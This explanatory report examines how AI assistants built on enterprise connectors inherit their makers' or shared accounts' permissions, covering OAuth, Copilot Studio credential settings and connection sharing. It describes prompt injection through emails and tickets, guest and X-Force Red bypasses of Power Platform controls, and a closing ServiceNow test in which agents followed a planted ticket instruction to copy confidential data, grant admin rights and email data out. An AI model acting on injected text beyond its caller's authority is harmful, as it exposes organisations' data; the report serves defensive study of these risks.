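# Giving AI assistants actions through existing enterprise connectors: the risk of inherited permissions

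## What is an enterprise connector, and how did AI assistants come to use it?

An enterprise connector is reusable software that lets one business system operate another. A company that wants its workflow software to read a mailbox or update a customer record could write its own code for each service's programming interface (API), the set of requests that the service accepts from other programs. A connector saves that work by wrapping the API in a list of ready-made operations. Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors as tools* describes connectors as "proxies" or "wrappers" around APIs. The same connectors work in Microsoft's workflow product Power Automate, its app builder Power Apps, and Copilot Studio, where customers build AI assistants. They connect to Microsoft's own services and to outside ones such as Salesforce, and a company can write custom connectors for services that don't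 already have one.

Connectors are older than the assistants that now use them. An assistant here is a language-model system that can call operations in other services; vendors often call it an agent. When it works through a connector, it acts with a credential that somebody supplied, sometimes for another purpose. Inherited permissions are those the assistant has because of that credential, rather than because someone granted them for its task.

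### One workflow, from sign-in to saved file

Microsoft's Power Automate template *Save Office 365 email attachments to OneDrive for Business* copies every attachment that reaches a mailbox into a OneDrive folder. It uses two connectors, one for Outlook mail and one for OneDrive file storage. Microsoft's *Connectors architecture* divides a connector's operations into triggers and actions. A trigger starts a workflow when something happens, which in this template is the arrival of an email. An action is a single operation, such as creating a file, sending an email or deleting a record.

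Neither connector works until somebody supplies an account. Microsoft's *Office 365 Outlook* explains that the person who builds the workflow, called the maker, selects "Sign In" and gives an Office 365 account. This creates a connection, which is a connector joined to a stored credential for one account. The workflow can then reach whatever that account can reach through the connector. Other vendors' systems work the same way. UiPath, which sells a rival automation platform, says its integration service "impersonates" the user who created a connection, even after that user shares the connection with colleagues.

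Most platforms of this kind rely on OAuth, an open standard for giving software limited access to an account, so the stored credential is usually a token rather than a password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, explained that people had been giving their passwords to outside programs, which gave those programs far more access than they needed. The only way to cut off one program was to change the password, which cut off all of them. An OAuth access token instead lets software call a service for an account within stated limits and for a limited time. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning her password.

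For the mailbox workflow, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

1. The maker chooses the mail connector. The platform sends her browser to the mail provider's sign-in server, with a request that names the permissions it wants.
2. She signs in there, so the platform never receives her password, and she approves the request.
3. The sign-in server sends her browser back to the platform with a temporary authorisation code.
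4. The platform's own server presents the code to the mail provider and gets an access token in return.
5. The platform stores the token and attaches it to each call it makes to the mailbox.

Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal Cross-app Attacks*, call this account linking, because it joins a user's account in one service to their account on the connector platform. (They studied it because it can go badly wrong, which is a subject of its own.)

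The permissions named in the first step are scopes, labels on the token that limit which kinds of operation it permits. Scopes tend to be coarse. Lansweeper, which makes IT inventory software, lists default scopes for its Outlook connector that cover managing email, sending email and managing the calendar. None is as narrow as "read attachments". Luo and colleagues observed that integration platforms most often hold all of an app's scopes, including the privileged ones, because the platforms are meant to control the app fully.

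Access tokens expire, so the sign-in server can also issue a refresh token, which the platform exchanges for a new access token of the same or narrower scope. This lets the workflow keep running after the maker has approved access once. The Power Platform, the product family that includes Power Automate, stores the credentials so that it does not have to ask for consent at each request for data, according to Microsoft's *Connecting and authenticating to data sources*. However, it records consent separately for each application. Approving a connection for one workflow does not approve it for every other, so someone has to attach it to each new use.

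The account doesn't have to belong to a person. A service account belongs to software, and several systems often share one. Companies like service accounts for workflows that have to keep running after the employee who built them leaves. OAuth also lets a program obtain a token in its own name, with no user present, through what Hardt calls the client credentials grant.

A connection usually permits many more actions than its workflow uses. Microsoft's training material for the Outlook connector lists actions that send email, delete email, and create or delete contacts and calendar events. The attachment workflow uses none of these, and they do no harm there because its maker set every step in advance. Those fixed steps, much more than the credential, protect the mailbox from deletion.

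### How a language model calls an action

A language model produces text, so it cannot send an email by itself. The software around it has to turn some of that text into calls. Usually, the platform gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, the common name for actions a model can choose. The model replies with the name of a tool and the input values. Ordinary code then makes the call and returns the result to the model, which either answers the user or picks another tool.

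The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises this exchange. It is an open protocol that assistants use to discover and call tools on other systems. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), one message retrieves a server's list of tools and another calls one of them. Each entry in the list has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts and which of them it requires.

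Suppose an employee asks an assistant to file the contract that Dana sent last week. The employee is the caller, the person whose request the assistant is serving. The model might choose a tool that searches mail and fill in Dana's name and the word "contract". Once the tool returns the message, the model might choose another tool that creates a file, and fill in a folder and a file name. Nobody specified that sequence beforehand, and the same assistant would make different calls if the request or the mail were different.

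Microsoft's *MCP Servers or Connectors in Copilot Studio?*, a guide for makers, calls tool descriptions "instructions without instructions", because the model relies on them to decide when and how to call each tool. The model can also choose a tool's inputs. In Copilot Studio, a maker can fix an input in advance, such as the recipient of an email, or leave it on "Dynamically fill with AI", which lets the model supply the value at run time.

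A model can use a connector without receiving the credential. In Copilot Studio, the connector framework obtains, stores and refreshes the access tokens, and the model only names the tool. Other systems use a token vault, a service that obtains and stores access tokens for many applications. A model cannot reveal a token it has never received, but withholding the token does not limit the calls the model can make. A model that can choose the "send email" tool can send email with that tool's token, even if it cannot read the token.

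The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled". It says a human should always be able to deny a call, but "should" in a technical standard marks a recommendation, so an application can follow the protocol without giving anyone that ability.

### From connector to assistant tool

Microsoft already had a large stock of connectors when language-model assistants arrived, and in 2023 it passed 1,000 certified connectors, which are those that have gone through its review for outside publishers. At its Build conference that May, it announced that connectors could extend Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, as plugins. Later that year it opened a limited preview that let developers use their existing certified connectors this way. "All you do is enable your connector as a plugin!" the company told them. Desk365, a help-desk product, did so, which let its customers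 ask Copilot for the tickets created in the last three hours. Blackbaud, which makes fundraising software for charities, did the same with its donor data.

Connectors were attractive because they were easy to reuse, and this extended to security. In guidance from late 2024, Microsoft told developers that connector plugins used the same authentication process as custom connectors and were certified and packaged like regular connectors. A connector did not need a new kind of credential for a model to call it.

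By then Copilot Studio had a more deliberate route called connector actions. A maker picked a connector, selected individual actions from it, and wrote a description for each. Copilot could call only the selected actions. Microsoft urged makers to write descriptions in the terms callers would use, so that Copilot could find the action without explicit instruction. An administrator had to enable the connector action before anyone could use it. For testing, the maker chose an existing connection or created a new one. Deleting the connector action did not remove any connection to the data source.

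MCP appeared in November 2024, and its first version already had messages for listing and calling tools (Model Context Protocol, 2024). Microsoft added the protocol to Copilot Studio in 2025 "using connector infrastructure", so an MCP server became another connector, with the same authentication methods and data policies. A maker can now enter the server's address in a setup wizard, then create a new connection or use an existing one (Microsoft, *Connect your agent to an existing Model Context Protocol (MCP) server*). With the older connectors, a maker adds actions by hand and they stay the same until the maker changes them. This matters for permissions because an assistant connected to an MCP server automatically gets any new tools the server's owner adds.

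Other companies also connect AI assistants to outside services. Luo and colleagues had already counted ChatGPT's plugins, an early way of giving OpenAI's assistant such access, among the platforms that link users' accounts. The connectors directory for Anthropic's assistant Claude listed more than 950 MCP servers in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An administrator can authorise one of these connectors once for a whole organisation, and users then "inherit access" through the groups they already belong to. Zapier, an older workflow company, now turns its customers' connected apps into MCP tools, which Copilot Studio and other assistants can call. The protocol's maintainers reported in Model Context Protocol (2026) that developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. Downloads are a poor measure of use because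 automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft executives all endorsed the release.

### Whose authority the assistant borrows

Under the principle of least privilege, an old rule in security engineering, a program should have only the permissions its task needs. Applying the rule to an assistant requires knowing its effective permissions, meaning what the account's rights, the token's scopes and the assistant's list of actions together allow it to do. For example, a broad token matters less if the only available action reads a calendar, and an action that deletes records will fail if the account has no right to delete them.

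A program with more authority than its task needs can do damage without any malice or malfunction. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the incident that gave this problem its name. In about 1977, customers of Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records. The customer could not have written there directly. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's "authority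 stemming from two sources", the customer and the permission staff had given it, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. More generally, a confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority.

An assistant with a connection can end up in the compiler's position. The maker chooses whether requests run under each caller's own account (end-user credentials, the default in Copilot Studio) or under the maker's account for everyone (maker-provided credentials). In the second case, a caller may see information that only the maker should see, a danger Microsoft describes as oversharing.

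The assistant also takes in text from people who are neither maker nor caller. In prompt injection, somebody places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. In guidance from late 2024, Microsoft gave emails and support tickets as examples, and warned that an attacker might use them to make an assistant give wrong answers or even call actions. It advised organisations that must use untrusted data to plan for a breach and to block sensitive operations unless a human intervenes. Few business systems are as open to strangers as a mailbox. The attachment workflow would only save the files attached to a hostile email, but an assistant has to read the email to be useful.

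The maker of that workflow signed in once and approved access to her mailbox for a sequence of steps she could inspect in full. If she later builds an assistant, Copilot Studio prompts her to create a connection only if none exists. Adding the Outlook tool group "Manage emails" gives the assistant four actions, two of which send mail. The assistant can run these actions under the same account and stored approval as the workflow. The credential she approved for copying attachments into a folder is then available for reading and sending mail whenever the model selects those actions.

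## Whose permissions does the assistant use when it calls a connector?

An assistant calls a connector with the permissions of whichever account the connection uses. In Copilot Studio, the assistant's maker chooses whether each tool uses the maker's account or the caller's, so one assistant can read calendars with each caller's account and update customer records with the maker's.

The account that a connector uses usually belongs to the caller, the maker, software that several systems share, or the assistant itself. The choice of account determines whose permissions the assistant uses and whose name appears in the log of the target service (the mailbox, database or other system that the connector operates).

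### End-user credentials

With end-user credentials, the person using the assistant signs in with their own account. For example, when an employee in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, asks an assistant to look up a customer, the assistant shows a sign-in card or link for the customer database and continues once the employee has signed in. If the employee is already signed in to an account that the database accepts, the assistant might reuse that session, according to Microsoft, so the employee may see no prompt. If the account lacks a permission the call needs, the call fails.

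The stored credential also belongs to the user. The connector framework underneath Copilot Studio keeps access tokens, so Microsoft's statement to makers that Copilot Studio "doesn't store any credentials" can only describe Copilot Studio itself. When the user's token expires or the service revokes it, the assistant asks them to sign in again. They can also withdraw the permission on a connections page. The database checks the user's rights and logs the lookup under their name.

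Microsoft recommends user authentication when only certain people may see the data, or when the assistant acts on a user's behalf. The chat channel must be able to handle the sign-in. Copilot Studio supports user authentication for tools in Teams, in SharePoint and on a company's own website, but not in mobile apps or on the demo website that makers use for testing.

Software often passes the caller's authority along through an on-behalf-of flow. In this OAuth exchange, a service that has received a user's token trades it for another token that works at the next service. An assistant cannot open the sign-in page itself in Microsoft's version, as Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* explains, so it depends on the application the caller is using:

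1. The caller signs in to the chat application, which obtains a token addressed to the assistant.
2. The application passes this token to the assistant's software, which checks that it is valid.
3. The assistant's software sends the token to the sign-in server, proves its own identity, and asks for a token for the customer database.
4. The server checks that the caller or an administrator has consented to the permissions requested, then issues the new token.
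5. The assistant's software calls the database with the new token.

Microsoft says that in Entra ID, its directory of accounts, the new token identifies the user as its subject and the assistant as its actor. These are separate fields, designed partly for audits, so a log can show that the assistant made the request with the user's access. If a service records only the subject, its log will show only the user.

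### Maker-provided credentials

With maker-provided credentials, the maker signs in once while building the tool, and the platform stores her connection. Callers never sign in to the target service, which checks the maker's rights on every call and logs her name, no matter who made the request. Microsoft's training material warns makers that an assistant with event triggers performs all its actions "as you", even when other people are using it (Microsoft).

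Makers often have an ordinary reason to let an assistant use their own credentials. On Microsoft's support forum, Duffy (2026) described an assistant meant to answer colleagues' questions with data from ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests. Duffy had read-only access to ServiceNow and wanted the assistant to use it for everyone. Changing the tool's setting to "maker-provided credentials" worked. Because the account was read-only, colleagues could not change anything through the tool, but they could now see data without ServiceNow checking whether their own accounts allowed it.

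Microsoft's guidance reserves the arrangement for low-risk uses and for data that callers may see anyway. Its examples are a weather forecast and the phone number of the support team for a postal code. *Inside Copilot Studio*, from the access-management software vendor BeyondTrust, describes a riskier assistant that answers questions in the chat program Slack about tickets in Jira, a project tracker. If the maker connected Jira with her own account and opened the assistant to all Slack users, guest subcontractors could ask about tickets they have no right to open.

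The risk is greater if the assistant does not check who the caller is. In a February 2026 security post, Microsoft described a help desk assistant whose maker connects it to a company database and requires no authentication because it is "only" for internal use. Anyone with the link can then use it. Because no caller is signed in, database access has to rely on a stored credential. Microsoft added that readers might be surprised by how common such assistants are.

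Background assistants are the main case where maker-provided credentials have been required. An event trigger starts such an assistant when a file arrives, a task changes or a set time passes, so there may be no caller to sign in. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* says that a trigger can use only the maker's credentials, and that each action needs working maker authentication for the assistant to run on its own. An action that requires a user's sign-in sends a request for credentials, and the run cannot continue until somebody responds. Administrators who block maker-provided credentials therefore also stop scheduled and event-driven assistants from working.

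*Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, a practitioner's guide, advises makers to treat these credentials like a service account's. In its example, an assistant answers holiday queries by email. Its maker leaves on the actions that send and reply to mail and turns off those that list and read it. The trigger already delivers each new message, so the assistant does not need to search the mailbox.

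This requirement is starting to loosen. In a notice republished by the IT firm itelio, Microsoft announced that triggers that run on end-user credentials would enter public preview from July 30, 2026. The user would still be absent when the trigger fires, so the platform would presumably have to keep an authorisation the user gave earlier. Triggers built the older way, on Power Automate, still work as before.

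### A shared service account

An administrator sets up a service account and stores its password, key or certificate in the connection. Nobody signs in when the assistant runs, and every call reaches the target service under the service account's identity. A company might choose this when callers have no accounts in the target service. In Copilot Studio, a maker could get much the same result by signing in to a tool's connection with the service account and selecting maker-provided credentials.

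An account shared by several systems accumulates the permissions each one needs. Suppose a nightly import job, a reporting tool and an assistant all use one account for the customer database. The import job has to overwrite records, so the account must have permission to do that, and the assistant gets the same permission even if it was built only to answer questions. If the import job later needs access to billing data, the assistant may gain that access without anyone changing the assistant.

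All three systems also appear in the logs under one name, so an investigator who finds an overwritten record can't tell from the account name whether the import job or the assistant overwrote it. Maker-provided credentials cause a similar problem, since the log doesn't distinguish the maker's own work from the assistant's.

### An identity of the assistant's own

A company can instead create a dedicated account for an assistant. Microsoft's product for this, Entra Agent ID, is now generally available (Microsoft). An administrator sets up the identity and its credentials and approves its permissions. When the assistant runs, its software obtains a token in the assistant's own name, without a user taking part. This suits background work that belongs to no particular employee, such as monitoring a shared queue. Some services accept only user accounts, so Microsoft also lets an administrator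 give the assistant its own user account.

The target service then identifies the assistant as the caller, and the company can reduce the assistant's rights without affecting an employee or another system. Finding the assistant's requests in the logs may still take some work. Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365 data, logs a request from an agent identity as an application's and a request from an agent's user account as a user's. Microsoft says an investigator has to match these entries against separate sign-in logs to find out which came from assistants.

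An assistant can have its own identity in the directory and still reach data with its maker's permissions. Copilot Studio can automatically give each assistant an Entra identity, a feature Microsoft describes as a preview. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that the permissions attached to that identity specify which connectors the assistant may use. They don't grant access to mail or files, and Entra currently enforces them only when the assistant runs in Teams. The credential in the connection, which may be the maker's, still determines which mailbox or database records the assistant can open.

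### Calculating what the assistant can do

The four arrangements differ in whose account the connection holds, but the same formula gives the effective permissions in each case. Treat a permission as an operation on a particular object, such as "read record 17". Then

E = P(h) ∩ S ∩ A

where:

- h is the account that holds the connection.
- P(h) is everything the target service allows that account to do.
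- S is everything the token's scopes allow.
- A is everything the assistant's available actions can request.

The symbol ∩ keeps only the permissions that appear in all three sets. A caller u who can use the assistant then gains

E \ P(u)

which means everything in E that the caller could not do with his own account. An assistant with several connections has an E for each, and its total permissions are all of these put together.

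E is an upper limit, because the model may never make some of the calls available to it. The maker's written instructions do not reduce E. She might tell the assistant to discuss only the caller's own customers, but the database does not receive that instruction and will return any record the account is allowed to read.

In an invented example, the maker of a help desk assistant can read and edit 50,000 customer records. The caller, a new member of the support team, can read 200 of them and edit none. The connector offers 12 actions, all switched on, including one that reads a customer record and one that edits it. The token's scopes allow both operations on any record. If reading and editing each record count as separate permissions, the maker has 100,000 permissions on customer records and the caller has 200.

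| | Maker-provided credentials | End-user credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Account that holds the connection | Maker's | Caller's |
| Records the assistant can read | 50,000 | 200 |
| Records the assistant can edit | 50,000 | 0 |
| Permissions the caller gains | 99,800 | 0 |
| Name in the database's log | Maker's | Caller's |

Maker-provided credentials let the caller read 49,800 more records and edit all 50,000. With end-user credentials, the caller gains no additional access, whatever actions the connector offers. The model can still choose the edit action, but the database will reject the call.

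If the maker switched off the edit action, S and P(h) would stay the same but A would shrink, and the caller could no longer edit the 50,000 records through the assistant. He could still read 49,800 records that he cannot open himself, because the read action works on all of them. Giving the assistant its own identity doesn't automatically fix this either. If that identity could read 5,000 records, including the caller's 200, he would still gain access to 4,800. The risk depends on how much the account can do compared with each person who uses the assistant.

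### What end-user credentials still allow

With end-user credentials, h and u are the same person, so E cannot contain anything outside P(u). According to Microsoft's developer guide *MSAL & Entra Agent IDs*, an assistant built on the on-behalf-of flow "never gets blanket permissions". This is true in the sense that the assistant cannot exceed the rights of the person it serves, but those rights may be very broad.

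If the maker of the help desk assistant opens it herself, end-user credentials give it all 100,000 of her permissions, just as maker-provided credentials would. If she asks for one customer's phone number, the assistant needs permission to read only one record, so the other 99,999 permissions are surplus. Even when the new colleague asks the same question, the assistant has 199 more permissions than it needs. End-user credentials don't enforce least privilege, because they limit the assistant to what the caller can do rather than to what the task requires.

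Companies give people the access they need for their whole job, and the assistant receives as much of it as the connector's scopes and actions allow. This matters most when the caller has done nothing wrong. For example, a customer might put a prompt injection in a support ticket. The assistant would then act for the customer with the caller's authority, and the database would log any change under the caller's name. Microsoft presents end-user credentials as a way to help prevent damaging actions, because each user can reach only what their own account allows. That argument is strong for callers who try to exceed their rights, but much weaker when a senior manager's assistant reads a hostile ticket.

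End-user credentials are still safer in most cases, even against such tickets, because they limit the damage to what the person using the assistant is permitted to do. With the maker's credentials, a hostile ticket could reach all 50,000 records whenever anyone used the assistant. With end-user credentials, it could reach only 200 records when the new colleague used the assistant, and could edit none of them.

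### The default in Copilot Studio

Many makers will keep whichever setting they find, so the default matters. Microsoft's documentation and outside researchers give different accounts of it.

Connectors and flows use end-user credentials by default, according to Microsoft's documentation on security warnings. If a maker switches to maker-provided credentials, an automatic security scan warns them before they publish. The documentation gives no start date for this default, but Microsoft's February 2026 security post describes it, so it was in place by then. Duffy's forum post from January 2026 is also consistent with this default, since Duffy had to switch the ServiceNow tool to maker-provided credentials manually.

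But the February post also gives "the default setting of certain tools" as a reason makers end up sharing their own access. Microsoft did not name the tools in that passage, but one is computer use, which lets an assistant operate a Windows computer with a virtual mouse and keyboard. Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)* marks maker-provided credentials as the default and warns that anyone using a shared assistant can then act with its maker's access on that machine. Pluto Security, which examined Copilot Studio's settings, lists the same default.

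BeyondTrust reported that Copilot Studio "often selects" maker-provided credentials when someone sets up a tool. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a BeyondTrust researcher, made a stronger claim in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, saying without mentioning exceptions that Copilot Studio "defaults to the creator's own credentials" for a tool's connection.

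The claim that tools "often" default to the maker's credentials is compatible with Microsoft's documentation, because the default differs between tools. Without "often", the claim contradicts what Microsoft writes about connectors. BeyondTrust doesn't list the tools it checked, so its researchers may have looked mainly at tools like computer use, or at an earlier version of the product. On the present evidence, an ordinary connector uses the end user's credentials by default, and computer use defaults to the maker's. Older event triggers offer no choice of credentials.

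"Default" has a second meaning here, which may add to the confusion. Both kinds of credential are enabled by default in each environment, the administrative unit that holds a company's assistants (Microsoft). This means only that makers may pick either one. An administrator can now remove the maker-provided option, but it stays available until they do.

### Which arrangements companies use

The most direct figures come from a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, ran online in January 2026. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reported 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells identity and access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. One question asked how an assistant's identity typically appears when it performs an action:

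| Identity | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity (one that belongs to running software) | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The assistant's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to 174%, so many respondents must have chosen more than one answer. "A human user's identity" could mean the maker's or the caller's, so the responses don't show how many companies use maker-provided credentials.

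The survey also asked what typically determines an assistant's access. The most common answer was predefined rules or automation logic (25%), followed by the permissions of the person making the request (23%), the assistant's own permissions (18%), and a shared or generic account (11%). Another 16% were unsure. The 23% is the survey's closest figure for the use of end-user credentials.

Some of the survey's headlines overstate its data. One states that most AI agents do not operate as distinct identities, but the survey counted respondents' descriptions of their organisations, and some organisations may run many more agents than others. The summary also reports that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish an assistant's activity from a person's. That figure covers everyone except the 32% who said they could do so "very clearly", so it may include people who can do it fairly well.

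The survey answers suggest that inherited permissions are common. About half of respondents (52%) said that assistants at least sometimes inherit access intended for a human or another system, while 29% said this happens rarely or never. About three-quarters (74%) agreed that assistants often receive more access than they need, although most of them agreed only "somewhat". The survey recorded opinions and did not measure actual permissions, and its sponsor sells a remedy for the problem.

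A maker who reuses a working connection can skip much of the work of setting up and maintaining authentication. Half of the survey's respondents estimated that this work takes at least a day of engineering time for a typical assistant, and 7% put it at more than ten days. Another third did not know. Baron suggests that shared accounts and inherited permissions become practical shortcuts under these conditions.

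## How do permissions spread beyond the person who granted them?

A connection begins with one person signing in, but other people can end up using it. Its owner may share an app or workflow that contains it. A colleague may attach that workflow to an assistant, which another assistant may then call. The resulting actions can still run under the owner's account, even though the owner shared the workflow only with that colleague.

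### Sharing an app

Microsoft's *Share resources used by canvas apps* describes how Power Apps used to share some connections automatically. If an app connected to a SQL Server database with a stored username and password, a maker who shared the app also shared the connection. The maker saw a message about this before confirming. Other connections, such as those to OneDrive, required each user to sign in.

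When sharing an app automatically shares its connection, Microsoft calls the connection implicitly shared, and it warns about apps that use a filter to hide data. Suppose a maker builds a staff directory on a table that also contains salaries, and filters the salaries out. The filter exists only in the app, and the database checks the maker's account, which can read the whole table. Colleagues who receive the app also receive the connection, so any of them can build a second app without the filter and read the salaries. If the maker's account can write to the table, they can also build an app that changes the data, even if the first app is read-only.

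The maker meant to share a short list of actions, but she shared her account's rights in that database, which let her colleagues choose the actions themselves.

### Run-only users and co-owners

According to Microsoft's *Share a cloud flow*, run-only users of a Power Automate workflow, which Microsoft calls a flow, can start it but not edit it. The owner decides whether these users must supply their own connections or use ones already embedded in the flow.

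A single flow can use both the connections of the person running it and those of its owner. In an example from Microsoft's *Manage connection access while sharing button flows to enable richer scenario*, an employee presses a button and describes a software bug. The flow files the bug through the employee's connection, so the bug is recorded under the employee's name. It then sends a confirmation email from the flow owner's mailbox. The employee can use that mailbox only to send this one message, because the owner fixed the flow's steps.

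Co-owners have much more freedom, because they can add and remove actions and add further owners, including guests from outside the company. They cannot change the credentials behind another owner's connection, but they can use the connection within the flow. A co-owner of the attachment workflow could therefore add a step that sends email from the maker's mailbox. Unlike users of older Power Apps, who could build new apps on a shared connection, the co-owner can't build a new flow on this one, because it works only in the flow where its owner created it.

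An owner can also make a SharePoint list a co-owner, which gives everyone who can edit the list the right to edit the flow. If somebody later gives a contractor edit access to the list to update delivery dates, the contractor can also change what the flow does with its owner's account. The person who gave her access may not know that the flow exists. Microsoft advises owners to grant run-only access unless people need to edit a flow together.

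### When an assistant calls a flow

Microsoft's *Create an agent flow as a tool* explains how a maker can turn an existing flow into a tool for an assistant by changing its trigger and adding a step that returns an answer. The flow keeps its connections. At first, flows called by an assistant could use only these embedded connections. Microsoft later let callers supply their own, on 21 May 2024 according to the technology blog azurecurve (2024). This choice is in the flow's run-only settings, so someone reviewing only the assistant could miss it.

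Suppose a maker gives an assistant the bug-filing flow and a calendar tool that uses end-user credentials. The account that acts then depends on the flow's settings:

| Action | If the flow embeds its connections | If the caller supplies them |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant reads the calendar | Caller's account | Caller's account |
| Flow files the bug | Flow owner's account | Caller's account |
| Flow sends the email | Flow owner's account | Caller's account |

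The flow's owner may be neither the person who triggers it nor the person who built the assistant. She may have built her mailbox connection into the flow years ago so that ten colleagues could run it with a button, and a co-owner may since have made it available to everyone who can chat with the assistant.

Administrators can close this route by blocking maker-provided credentials. Each caller must then sign in for every connection the flow uses, according to Microsoft. But if a company manages its own encryption keys, its flows cannot yet run on the caller's credentials when an assistant calls them. Microsoft tells these companies to set specific connections in the flow instead, which is a looser credential arrangement.

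### "All You Need Is Guest"

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, showed at the Black Hat security conference in August 2023 how far a shared connection could spread. He focused on guests, outsiders a company adds to its Microsoft directory so that they can work on shared files. A guest should be able to reach only what somebody has deliberately shared with them.

Several defaults undermined that rule, Bargury writes on his blog, mbgsec. Any Teams user could invite a guest by adding them to a team. Employees had also shared connections with everyone in the company, often by mistake, and "everyone" included guests. *Dark Reading*'s preview of the talk, *Rogue Azure AD Guests Can Steal Data via Power Apps* (2023), called this a "toxic combination".

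Guests could get around two further barriers. They had no Power Apps licence by default, but The Register's *Microsoft 365 guests + Power Apps = security nightmare* (2023) reported that a free trial was enough. Bargury found that Power Apps accepted a licence from any organisation the user belonged to, including one the attacker had set up. Companies could also block particular connectors by policy, but Bargury had a way round this, which he did not reveal in the talk.

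The Power Platform stores credentials in a service called API Hub, which uses them on behalf of apps. Bargury found that a guest could call API Hub without going through an app. The guest could then copy every table in a database and every file in a storage account, and run commands on the database. These actions ran under the account of the employee who had created the connection.

Bargury says Microsoft's security response team gave him "some heat" before the talk. His slides for the event, *All You Need Is Guest*, described a strong collaboration on fixes. After the talk, Microsoft asked him to keep the policy bypass private for longer, and it resolved his case in November 2023. In May 2024 he wrote that the guest method still worked, mostly at large enterprises and government customers (mbgsec, 2024).

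By then Microsoft had changed how apps share connections. Microsoft (2023) announced "secure implicit connections" that March and made them the default for new apps, in preview, on 15 August, according to *Secure implicitly shared connections in preview* (2023). General release followed around the turn of the year. Users no longer receive the connection itself. Instead, the app sends its queries to a proxy, which works only with that app and rejects any query the app does not define, according to Microsoft's *Secure implicit connections*. Queries still reach the database under the maker's account, but users can no longer get around the staff directory's salary filter by building a second app.

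The change did not fix older apps automatically. Their makers have to convert them and revoke the connections users already hold. Microsoft's *General availability of Secure Implicit Connections* points administrators to a report they can use to find the affected apps.

*Powering up*, by Joshua Magri of IBM's X-Force Red, describes an attack through one such connection. X-Force Red attacks clients' systems at their request. During a 2022 engagement, the team found that someone had widely shared a connection to a database inside the client's network. Power Apps blocked free-form commands to such databases, but the team found another operation that ran them. From the database server, the team took control of the client's whole account directory. IBM reported the bypass in February 2025. Microsoft first closed the case as social engineering, then rated it low severity.

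Magri suggests that Bargury's talk may have prompted the new sharing defaults. The talk may have hastened them, but Microsoft had announced the feature more than four months earlier.

### "Credential sharing as a service"

*AI Has Your Business Data* (Bargury, 2023) argues that the problem is more than a bad default, because low-code platforms, which let people build software with little or no programming, succeeded by avoiding the question of identity. Normally, an application needs its own identity, and somebody has to request it, justify its permissions and perhaps go through a security review. No large company could do that for the tens of thousands of small applications its employees build. The platforms therefore let applications impersonate their makers, and let makers share their access with colleagues. Bargury calls this "credentials-sharing-as-a-service".

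There is a good case for the practice. An accounts clerk who wants to file invoices automatically usually can't create a service account, and the IT department may not prioritize her request. She already has the right to read and move the invoices, so a workflow that uses her account does only what she could do by hand. Bargury himself credits low-code tools with "tremendous productivity benefits", because the employees who build the applications know the work. Lending a connection is also safer than emailing a colleague a password, because the colleague never sees it.

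This defence is strongest while the clerk is the only user. Once she shares the workflow, her colleagues may act with rights that no one gave them. The target service still enforces the limits on the clerk's account, and Power Automate can require users to connect with their own accounts, so Bargury's claim that the practice "completely negates the enterprise permission model" is overstated. But when the connection is embedded, the service cannot distinguish her colleagues' requests from hers.

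He is more persuasive about data leaving the company. A workflow can connect a business account to an employee's personal email account and copy data between them inside the platform's cloud, where the company may be unable to block it. He has a commercial interest in this argument because Zenity sells controls for these platforms. However, Magri's team at IBM had independently found an overshared connection.

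Bargury expected AI to increase the scale of the problem rather than change its nature, because employees would build far more applications. Copilot Studio creates identities automatically, which removes some of the paperwork, but the maker still has to find an account that can open the data.

### When one assistant passes work to another

Assistants can now delegate tasks to other assistants, often without the caller noticing. The permissions that apply depend on which account the final tool uses. If it uses the caller's account, the caller's permissions apply throughout. But if it uses the account of the person who made the second assistant, that person's permissions apply, even if the first assistant could do little alone.

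ServiceNow's Now Assist, a set of assistants for handling IT tickets and other business records, normally takes the first approach. AppOmni, a security company, published tests in 2025 by its researcher Aaron Costello. He found that Now Assist agents ran with the privileges of whoever started the conversation. They could also recruit one another, because of three defaults:

- The available language models supported a feature called agent discovery.
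- ServiceNow put agents published to the same chat channel on the same team.
- It marked each published agent as discoverable.

Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One could read and categorise tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. This user put an instruction in the description of his own ticket. When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with that ticket, it called on the second, and together they copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, where he could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

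The agents acted on the user's text with the administrator's authority. Limiting the first agent to a few actions gave little protection because it could use the second agent's. In the earlier formula, A must include the actions of every agent that an assistant can recruit. Dividing tools among several assistants reduces privilege only if something also stops the assistants from calling one another. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

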